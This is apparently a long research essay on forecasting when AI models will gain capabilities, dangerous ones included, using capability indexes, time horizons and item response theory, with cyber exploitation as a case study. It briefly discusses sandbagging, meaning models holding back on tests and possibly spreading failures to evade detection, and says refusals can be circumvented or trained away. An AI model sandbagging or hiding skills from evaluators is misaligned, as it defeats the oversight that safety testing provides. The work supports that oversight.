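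An apparent change in the speed of progress may also come from a change in the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that growth in the index nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 of their original units a year. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The scale may therefore have given more weight to the strengths of the newest models, making their progress look faster. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could have produced the same data.

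A forecast of order can still hold if a scale's units are uneven, because stretching the scale does not change which of two points is higher. If a biology task is easier than a cyber task on the same scale, it stays easier however researchers space the units. A more serious problem is that the mix of benchmarks can change what the scale measures, and this can change the order of models and tasks.

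When tasks lie on separate scales, forecasting the order in which models will master them requires forecasting how fast scores will rise on each scale. The next table shows invented scores for the best model on a cyber scale and a biology scale. One forecaster assumes that the score will keep rising by the same amount each year. The other assumes that 2^(score/10), which doubles with every ten points, will keep rising by the same amount each year.

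| Task | Score a year ago | Score now | Score needed | Years away if the score rises steadily | Years away if 2^(score/10) rises steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 90 | 100 | 120 | 2 | 6 |
| Biology | 98 | 100 | 106 | 3 | 4 |

The first forecaster expects the cyber capability to arrive before the biology capability, and the second expects the reverse, though they have the same measurements and agree on the order of difficulty within each field. A longer record might show that one of the units has given a straighter line so far. That would be a reason to prefer it, but the line could still bend later.

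Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show which field is moving faster over the long term. They can show how one model's strengths compare. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model's general score includes very little direct evidence about its cyber skills.

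### Which comparisons of order are safe

The distance between two tasks has to be large compared with the differences between models' strengths. Suppose that a model's ability in each field differs from its general ability by a random amount with a standard deviation of s points, independently in each field. If two tasks from different fields are D points apart in difficulty, the chance that a model acquires the easier one first as its general ability rises is

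Φ( D / (s√2) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table assumes that s is 5, the size of the gap in Epoch AI's mathematics example.

| Distance between the tasks | Chance that the easier one comes first |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 61% |
| 5 points | 76% |
| 10 points | 92% |
| 20 points | 99.8% |

GPT-5 scores twenty points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out about a year earlier. On these assumptions, a forecaster could rely on the order of two tasks in different fields if general progress at that pace would take six months or more to get from one to the other. The order would be less reliable if a developer had worked intensively on one field, or if the difficulty estimates were uncertain. Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. Those benchmarks are the closest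 to the capabilities that models don't have yet.

When two tasks are in the same field, a model's strength or weakness in that field affects both equally and cancels out, so a smaller distance between them can be enough. But the usual fields may not match models' actual abilities. After removing the first component from the scores of 19 models, Krakauer found that MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated with graduate-level science questions, while the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correlated with a programming test. These groups were not stable. The remaining correlation between MATH and the science questions was 0.92 among models released in the year to March 2024, but only 0.13 among those released in the following six months.

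The most reliable forecasts of order therefore compare tasks that differ greatly in difficulty and draw on the same narrow set of abilities. A model will very probably be able to exploit a simple, known software flaw before it can break into a well-defended network by itself. The network attack and helping to design a dangerous biological virus belong to different fields, so a general capability score can reliably predict which will come first only if one is much harder than the other.

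## How well the scales have predicted later models

Forecasting when a model will first be able to do a task requires knowing how capable future models will be and how difficult the task is. Suppose the best model scores 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the record rises by 14 points a year, and a task has a difficulty of 191. In about 18 months, a model should succeed at the task half the time. If the true difficulty is 181, the wait is about nine months. If the difficulty is right but the record rises by 20 points a year, the wait is about a year.

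The fourth premise of the forecasting argument is that forecasters can estimate a model's ability and a task's difficulty in advance. They have a reasonable record of estimating ability, but very little record of estimating the difficulty of tasks that no model can do.

### Forecasting ability

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capability scores of models that were the most capable when released. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Their forecast extends this line without using information about chips, data or research methods, so it can't predict a change in any of them.

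Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, a forecast that uses only data from before a past date. They deliberately chose September 2024, which was close to the worst possible moment to extrapolate. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, and every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low.

The error in such a forecast depends on how far back the data go. The current index leaves out models from before 2023, and only five of the models in Epoch AI's data had set a record score by September 2024, from GPT-4 at 126.2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. A straight line through those five reaches only about 131 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150. A forecaster with such a short data history could therefore have missed nearly all of the year's progress, though this isn't a strict backtest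 because the five scores come from a fit that includes later results.

The growth rate probably rose before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to 8 April 2024 and estimates that growth went from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. These ranges are wide even with data up to December 2025, and a forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had only a few months of data after the change.

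Ho and colleagues tested whether they could detect an acceleration soon after it began. In simulated data with moderate noise, they could detect a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But they also got false alarms in 38 percent of simulations where growth had not changed, and this rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration had a 10 percent chance of happening in a given period and the detector never missed one, an alarm would be correct only about 23 percent of the time. On the real data, the growth rate rose 1.95-fold, just short of their twofold threshold for an alarm.

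A different curve might have predicted the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four records: the index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a record and checked how well it predicted the next six months. On the first three records, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not settle on one growth rate.

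Nobody could have drawn the second line before reasoning models existed. The result is a good reason to use the newer trend now, but it doesn't help predict when another new training method will make that trend outdated.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not directed much reinforcement learning at tasks like these, where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, though the record may also be too short to show an acceleration. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. If progress in other fields did not speed up as much, the order in which models acquire skills across fields may also have changed.

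### Scoring the forecast for November 2026

Enough time has passed to compare the trend that Ho and colleagues published with what happened. Their units first have to be converted into index points, using the two models that fix the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150). A capability of C units corresponds to

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. Ho and colleagues put them at 1.81 and 1.97 units, and GPT-5 at 2.65. I used the June version to convert these units to Epoch AI's points, because it is at exactly 130 in Epoch AI's data. With GPT-5 at 150, one unit is worth about 23.8 points. This conversion puts the October version at 133.8, close to its actual score of 134.3.

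The next table starts from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and extends the trend to 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The ranges reflect only uncertainty about the growth rate.

| Sonnet version used for the conversion | Growth in points a year | Forecast for 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (correct) | 13.1 (10.7 to 16.0) | 166.5 (163.5 to 170.1) |
| October 2024 | 16.2 (13.2 to 19.7) | 170.3 (166.6 to 174.8) |

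Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174. This record was about 7.5 points higher than forecast and above the top of the forecast range. With the wrong version of Sonnet, the record would have fallen inside the range and the forecast would have looked successful.

The trend forecast a score of 174 for June 2027, but a model reached it about seven months earlier. That is a fairly good result for a straight line extended over 15 months. A forecaster who assumed no progress would have been 24 points too low, about three times the trend's error. But seven months is a long time for a safety team that planned to have its tests ready when the model arrived.

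The size of the forecast's error depends a good deal on when one measures it. The day before Fable 5.2 came out, the forecast was only 2.5 points too low, because the record was still GPT-6 Astra's 169. The forecast falls to about 163 if it starts from GPT-5's score in mid-November 2025, when Ho and colleagues' data ended.

The scale itself also changed a little. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra a score of 166, three points below the later figure. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. The choice of GPT-5 version adds some uncertainty, because the index originally set GPT-5 at medium effort to 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, whereas the figure of 2.65 units is for high effort.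 These differences could account for part of the 7.5 points, but probably not all.

A forecast based on more recent data was still too low for Fable 5.2. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Its trend gave 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90 percent interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that interval only about ten weeks after the forecast. One such result is not strong evidence of another acceleration, since about one in 20 models should score above the interval by chance.

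A correct forecast of a model's index score would not establish what the model could do in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Forecasting scores on named benchmarks

Safety teams usually care about particular tasks, so they have to turn a forecast of general ability into a forecast of scores on those tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to forecast benchmark scores. Two predict a score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then use an S-shaped curve to predict the score from it. The general measure is either the first principal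 component of the models' scores on other benchmarks or an Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between two models' answers.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next one. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

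| General measure of ability | Predicting from training compute | Predicting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts from release dates had smaller errors when they went through a general measure. This is limited evidence for a common scale, because there were few top models to predict and some test periods lasted only two months. The results are of little use for judging forecasts a year ahead. Release dates may have predicted better than training compute because they also reflect improvements in training methods.

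For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings, which are public for most leading models. They forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where a score of 1 matches a human expert). They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the work put into prompts, tools and surrounding software to help a model do its best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with their simple set-up and 62 percent with the best public one.

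| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, about as high as any score a developer reported before the forecast date. The high-elicitation forecast was therefore about six points too high, which is a good result for a forecast made almost a year earlier, when the best public score was in the sixties. The low-elicitation forecast is harder to judge because developers seldom use set-ups as simple as the one it assumes.

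The Cybench forecast was probably too low. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent of the challenges, ten percentage points above the high-elicitation forecast for January. But the model had ten attempts at each challenge, so the comparison makes the forecast look somewhat worse than it was. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models and that progress could be faster than they predicted.

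The forecasts were much less informative about order. With high elicitation, the central estimate for reaching 90 percent was March 2026 on SWE-bench Verified and December 2026 on Cybench, but the 95 percent intervals overlapped from April 2026 to September 2027. The central estimate for matching experts on RE-Bench was also December 2026, so the method did not clearly predict whether models would reach that level or 90 percent on Cybench first. The RE-Bench interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, was wide enough to fit almost any result.

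### Learning from other models' results

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced a way to forecast performance by comparing existing models within families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used public benchmark results instead of training new models, and assumed that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn training compute into a few general abilities. They found that the first principal component accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks.

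This is useful when a model already exists and someone wants to predict its performance on an expensive test. It is less useful for forecasting a model that does not exist yet because, as Pimpale and colleagues point out, a forecaster must test models from a new family before estimating the family's efficiency. The forecaster could instead extend an existing family to more compute, but this misses improvements in training methods between families and so tends to give forecasts that are too low.

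*Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) estimates several skills at once and gives each model family its own efficiency. It can predict a larger model's scores on many benchmarks from the results of a smaller model in the same family. A developer who has trained a small version could use these predictions to decide which tests to prepare for the large one. An outside forecaster would usually have to wait until the small version was public, and by then the large one may be public too.

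All these methods assume that scores follow a regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) questioned this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reviewed existing data on how task performance changes as models grow and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

This result is compatible with the fairly small errors that Pimpale and colleagues found. They tested six established benchmarks, each an average over many questions, on which models were already making progress. They also cite a 2024 study in which David Owen could predict average performance over many tasks but not performance on individual tasks. The methods are therefore most reliable for broad averages that have already begun to rise. They are less reliable for predicting when a model will first succeed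 at a particular attack, because that is a single task on which performance has not yet begun to rise.

### Why failures don't locate a task

The S-shaped curve helps a forecaster only if they know the task's difficulty on the scale. If every model tested so far has failed the task, the results set a lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit.

Suppose a model fails all 100 of its independent attempts at a task. Suppose also that the log-odds of success rise by 0.2 for each index point, close to the slope for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and that the record index score rises by 14 points a year. The next table is based on these assumptions.

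| Task's difficulty above the model's ability | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of 100 failures in a row | Years until models succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 4.7% | 0.8% | 1.1 |
| 25 points | 0.7% | 51% | 1.8 |
| 35 points | 0.09% | 91% | 2.5 |
| 50 points | 0.005% | 99.5% | 3.6 |
| 100 points | almost 0% | almost 100% | 7.1 |

The failures make a distance of 15 points very unlikely, but they fit 50 points and 100 points almost equally well. The forecaster can say the task is probably more than a year away, but has almost no evidence about whether it is three years away or seven. Even the lower limit depends on the slope, which nobody knows for an unsolved task. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the same 100 failures would be quite likely at a distance of 60 points and not surprising at 50.

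More attempts can help. At a distance of 35 points, a model that made 10,000 attempts would succeed about nine times, which is enough for a rough estimate of the difficulty. This is practical for short questions whose answers a computer can check. It would use a lot of compute for a task that takes an agent several hours, and it doesn't help if the attempts tend to fail for the same reason.

When a benchmark has few good scores, the estimate of its difficulty depends heavily on choices the researchers make before they see the data. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers raise any score below 0.1 percent to 0.1 percent before fitting the index, and they start by treating every difficulty between −50 and 50 on the raw scale as equally likely. If every model scored zero on a new benchmark, its estimated difficulty would largely reflect these choices.

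Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would make forecast dates too late. Their forecast of ability was also too low, which pushes the dates later still. For example, if a task appears to be 30 points beyond the best model, a forecaster who expects growth of 13 points a year will predict that models reach it in about 2.3 years. If the task is really only 20 points away and the best score rises by 19 points a year, as it did between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, models will reach it in just over one year.

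### Rating what a task demands

Forecasters need a way to estimate a task's difficulty before any model has succeeded at it. One option is to rate what the task requires, as the ADeLe Team does with its *General Scales*, the ratings of 18 capabilities described earlier. A forecaster could rate a new task before any model attempts it, compare the ratings with a model's record on other tasks, and estimate that model's chance of success.

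The method performed well above chance on kinds of task that were new to it, which is the most direct evidence that researchers can estimate a task's difficulty without testing models on it. But the models could do many of the new tasks, and telling an easy question from a hard one is simpler than ranking two questions that every model fails. Ranking those would require the method to extrapolate beyond the demands that any model has met. If it predicted a success rate near zero for both questions, a small error in the ratings could reverse their order.

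### Using the time that people need

METR, the organisation behind the time horizons mentioned earlier, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. If a task takes a person t minutes and a model's time horizon is h minutes, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This has the same form as the two-parameter model, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty. The advantage for forecasting is that people can time themselves on a task that no model can do, which gives it a place on the scale immediately.

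Task length is a good guide to average difficulty on METR's own tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in models' average success. But the researchers built the scale from these same tasks, most of which involve software, so the relationship may be weaker elsewhere. An expert might take a minute to answer a question about a rare virus that a model without the relevant knowledge could not answer, and a long but repetitive task may be easy for a model.

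Time horizons have grown roughly predictably. Ho and colleagues report METR's finding that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 56 minutes. For a model released nine months later, the seven-month trend predicts 136 minutes and the four-month trend predicts 265. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 289 minutes, which favours the faster trend. But its confidence interval in Epoch AI's data runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, which includes both predictions.

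The line that Ho and colleagues fitted to relate capability to time horizons also gives forecasts. Its formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability in their original units. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 after their data ended, so these two models provide a real test. Converting Epoch AI's index scores back into the original units gives predictions of about 180 and 390 minutes. The measured values that Lewis cites were 293 and 719 minutes.

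Both predictions were too low by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, which is only about three or four months of progress because time horizons were growing so fast. A forecaster who cared about dates could accept an error of this size, although it would grow if the relationship between the index and time horizons kept changing. The uncertainty becomes very large over longer periods. Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

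Even a good forecast of the time horizon can't be used to predict which of several tasks of similar length a model will manage first. Two eight-hour tasks have the same difficulty on METR's scale even if one needs only routine programming and the other needs an original idea. The order of difficulty can also differ between people and models, as it does for logical deduction and counting objects in pictures. Human time is probably most useful for comparing tasks of the same kind when one takes several times as long as another.

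### Predicting difficulty from the text

Estimating a task's difficulty from its description alone would take the least work. Researchers can train a program on the text of questions whose difficulty they already know, then apply it to new ones. This needs no human ratings or timings, and it can cover thousands of questions in a few minutes.

Results from human exams are discouraging. Yaneva and colleagues (2024) ran a contest to predict the difficulty of questions from the United States medical licensing exam, described in *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty and Response Time for Multiple-Choice Questions*. The best entry did only slightly better than predicting the average difficulty for every question. One likely reason is that a small change to the text, such as adding one tempting wrong option, can make an easy question hard.

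The ADeLe Team also compared its ratings with predictors trained directly on text. The ratings did better, especially on new kinds of task. This may be because text predictors learn shortcuts, such as that questions from a certain benchmark tend to be hard, which stop working when the benchmark changes. A predictor for unsolved tasks has the further problem that it learned difficulty only from questions that at least some models could answer.

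### Testing whether forecasters can predict the order

The studies described here test forecasts of scores, dates or success on individual questions. None predicted the order in which later models would solve tasks that all earlier models had failed, and then checked the prediction. A high R² on tasks that models can already do cannot replace that test, because the difficulties of those tasks come from the models' own results.

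Researchers could run this test at little expense. They would choose perhaps 50 unsolved tasks from several fields, publish one predicted order based on demand ratings and another based on human time, and test each new leading model on all 50. Fifty tasks make 1,225 pairs, so a method that ordered 80 percent of them correctly would be easy to distinguish from guessing, even though the pairs are not independent. They should also score pairs within a field separately from pairs across fields, because a method that could order programming tasks but not predict whether a programming task or a biology task would be solved first would do little to predict which dangerous capability comes next.

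## Predicting which dangerous capability comes next

The fifth premise of the forecasting argument is that dangerous capabilities fall on the scale as other capabilities do. To test this, researchers first have to define what makes a model "dangerous", and people use the word in at least four ways.

| What people may mean | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | The model can answer expert questions about pathogens | Multiple-choice tests |
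| Execution | The model breaks into a simulated company network by itself | Attempts on an isolated computer system |
| Uplift | A novice gets further with a harmful task by using the model than by using a search engine | Experiments with people |
| Compliance | The model helps with a harmful request instead of refusing | Harmful requests, often repeated over several turns |

Knowledge, execution and uplift are capabilities, but compliance is a tendency, because a developer can change it with a filter or a line of instructions without removing any of the model's knowledge. Compliance strongly affects how much harm a released model does. But a forecast of capability should leave it out, since determined attackers look for ways around refusals, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can train them away.

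Uplift is the closest of the four to actual harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* defines it as a ratio:

U = (people's performance with the model) / (people's performance without it)

The people without the model still have a search engine and other ordinary tools. If 2 percent of novices finish a task without the model and 10 percent finish with it, U is 5. If nobody finishes without it, U is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked. Uplift falls when search engines improve and can differ between beginners and experts, so a harmful task has no single position on a scale of uplift.

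### Hazardous knowledge follows ordinary knowledge

The evidence for the fifth premise is strongest for knowledge. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models released over 41 months on 3,773 four-option questions in biology and chemistry. They fitted the Rasch model with a 25 percent floor for guessing. In chemistry, accuracy ranged from 44 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 79.5 percent for GPT-5.5.

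Most of the questions cover ordinary science that someone would need before attempting anything harmful, and only 304 concern specific hazards. But ranking the models on those 304 gave nearly the same order as ranking them on the whole set, with a correlation of 0.93. By the conversion used earlier, about 89 percent of pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings. A model's general knowledge of science therefore predicts its hazardous knowledge well, at least in chemistry, which accounts for 265 of the 304 questions.

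The order is a much poorer guide to which hazardous facts a model will learn next. Jin and colleagues calculate a question's difficulty from the share of the 12 models that answer it correctly, so only ten difficulties are possible. Every question that three or fewer models get right receives the same difficulty, because three out of 12 is no better than guessing. The scale therefore can't rank the questions on which future models have the most left to learn.

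Safeguards can also distort measurements of knowledge. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent in chemistry but fell from 85 to 78 percent in biology. Jin and colleagues mark an empty reply as wrong. In their separate test of refusals, both models returned nothing in nearly four fifths of turns, probably because of a filter between the model and the user. The fall in biology may therefore reflect stricter filtering rather than lost knowledge. A forecaster who took the scores at face value would conclude that Anthropic's models had become stronger in chemistry than in biology.

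### From knowing to doing

On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, the best model scores are 87.5 percent in biology and 80.9 percent in chemistry, compared with 60.5 and 43.3 percent for experts in those fields. The four-ability index described earlier counts WMDP towards scientific knowledge, on which the best models were ahead of every human group. On agentic tasks, most runs of the index put the best models only at the level of a skilled generalist.

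Cybersecurity skills appeared in the same order. Jin and colleagues gave three models 75 public multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, and all three got more than 98 percent right. One was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI released about three years before any model could exploit flaws in every major web browser.

This order was broadly predictable. Training on text directly rewards recall, and a multiple-choice question takes only one step, whereas a model has to be very reliable at each step to finish a long task. But comparing models with people exaggerates the gap between knowledge and execution. Human experts specialise, so a model with broad recall can beat a chemist on a test that covers all of chemistry without being able to do a chemist's job.

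The order also doesn't show whether models will next become able to carry out a biological task or a cyber one. It implies only that execution follows knowledge within each field. The gap of about three years between knowledge and execution in cyber doesn't apply to biology either, because part of biological work takes place in a laboratory.

Jin and colleagues used a language model to grade the harmful instructions that 12 models wrote in response to 200 questions. Such grading takes less effort than testing execution directly, but the grades probably reflect how complete an answer looks more than whether anyone could use it. They cover completeness, ease of use, availability of materials and novelty, with no separate score for correctness. Average severity varied by less than nine points out of 100 across the models, and GPT-5.5 scored only three points higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo despite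 having far more knowledge. Three human experts also gave scores about 18 points lower than the grading model did.

### Why refusal scores don't form a ladder

Researchers can apply item response theory to refusals as easily as to mathematics by counting a safe answer as correct. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this for 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A high "ability" score in this analysis means only that the model behaves cautiously.

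The researchers analysed the 134 models with complete results and found three factors: strictness of refusal, truthfulness, and a third they call contextual harm. Together, these factors explained 77 percent of the variation between models, compared with 47 percent for a single factor. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness.

A higher capability score indicates a more capable model, but a stricter model isn't simply a better one, because a model that refuses more harmful requests also tends to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a benchmark that rewards answering requests that only look harmful. A developer can therefore raise one safety score and lower another by making the model refuse more of everything.

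An instruction can also move a model along the scale without teaching it anything, which it could not do to the same extent on a scale of chemistry knowledge. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models on every question that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, the typical model's estimated ability on HarmBench rose by 1.7 units. That multiplies the odds of a safe answer by more than five on a question of average discrimination (taken as 1).

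HarmBench seems to measure more than one thing. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 language models on 398 of its requests. About half are direct requests for something harmful, a quarter place the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best statistical model with a single dimension gave the true result a probability of about 72 percent on average (a geometric mean). With a separate dimension for each kind of request, the average rose to 77 percent.

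Some models are evidently more careful about copyright than about weapons, while others are the reverse, and a single score doesn't show this difference. This is consistent with the high correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, since two averages can be highly correlated even when each combines several tendencies.

Jin and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge can differ in how well they resist harmful requests. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same average knowledge, but Opus 4 scored 90 out of 100 for resistance over five rounds of persuasion and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60. Much of that gap came from empty replies. Across the 12 models, knowledge rose in every family, while resistance rose steeply in OpenAI's models and stayed below 75 in DeepSeek's.

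Refusals can still cause forecasting errors, because a model that declines a test question looks as if it lacks the skill. Developers should therefore test capabilities with refusals switched off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also offer a way to detect models that hold back on only part of a test, by looking for unlikely patterns of answers. Their method flagged at least 80 percent of these cases while wrongly flagging 10 percent of ordinary models. However, they tested it only on models told to change their behaviour on safety questions. A model that deliberately hid a dangerous skill might spread its failures more carefully to avoid detection.

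### The jump in cyber skill

Cybersecurity is the best test of the fifth premise so far, because a dangerous capability emerged while several organisations were measuring it. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Claude Mythos Preview followed a month later. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which both models tried to exploit flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

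The models showed a similar jump in a test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, which graded the worst crash each model could cause from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

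To compare this jump with the trend, Epoch AI built a cyber version of its index from about 15 benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, so some of the jump came between two versions of the same model.

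The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262 percent above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

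In cybersecurity, models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. A forecaster who knew in March that Opus 4.6 could find flaws but not exploit them could reasonably have predicted that exploit writing would come next. That prediction would have been right, but the order didn't indicate that the skill was only a month away.

Trends in the length of cyber tasks gave no such indication either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cyber tasks much as METR does for software, but at a success rate of 80 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. This raises the growth expected over one year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

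Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes on this measure. If it was typical of the best models of its time, the slower trend predicts about 28 minutes for April 2026 and the faster one about 40. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to determine its time horizon, and AISI says it can't tell whether the two models mark a new trend.

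Other estimates are similar to AISI's February figure. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI puts METR's doubling time for software tasks at 4.2 months. These estimates are good evidence that cyber and software skills had been growing at a similar pace, but forecasters who relied on any of these trends would have been surprised in April.

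Some cyber results were also more surprising than others. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on self-contained hacking challenges and a larger improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. A later checkpoint of the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and was the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, which it did in three of ten.

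### What a general scale would have predicted

Anthropic used a general scale to assess Mythos Preview. The model's system card describes this scale, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic used it to check whether its models were improving faster than before. It split the record of its best models at an earlier release, fitted a straight line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three releases marked the split.

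The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is highest when the record is split at Opus 4.6. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the system card's method, gives the slopes as 15.7 points a year before that model and 67.4 after it. The later slope covers only about two months, in which Anthropic's models gained as much as they normally would in more than eight. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* takes its title from this comparison and discusses whether those gains could be the start of a faster trend.

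On these figures, Mythos Preview was roughly four to seven months ahead of Anthropic's general trend, depending on the split, and about seven months ahead of the cyber trend. The two leads were similar in size, which the fifth premise predicts because a model that moves further up a general scale should gain cyber skills along with everything else. This also fits the account of Carlini and colleagues, who write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to exploit flaws, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

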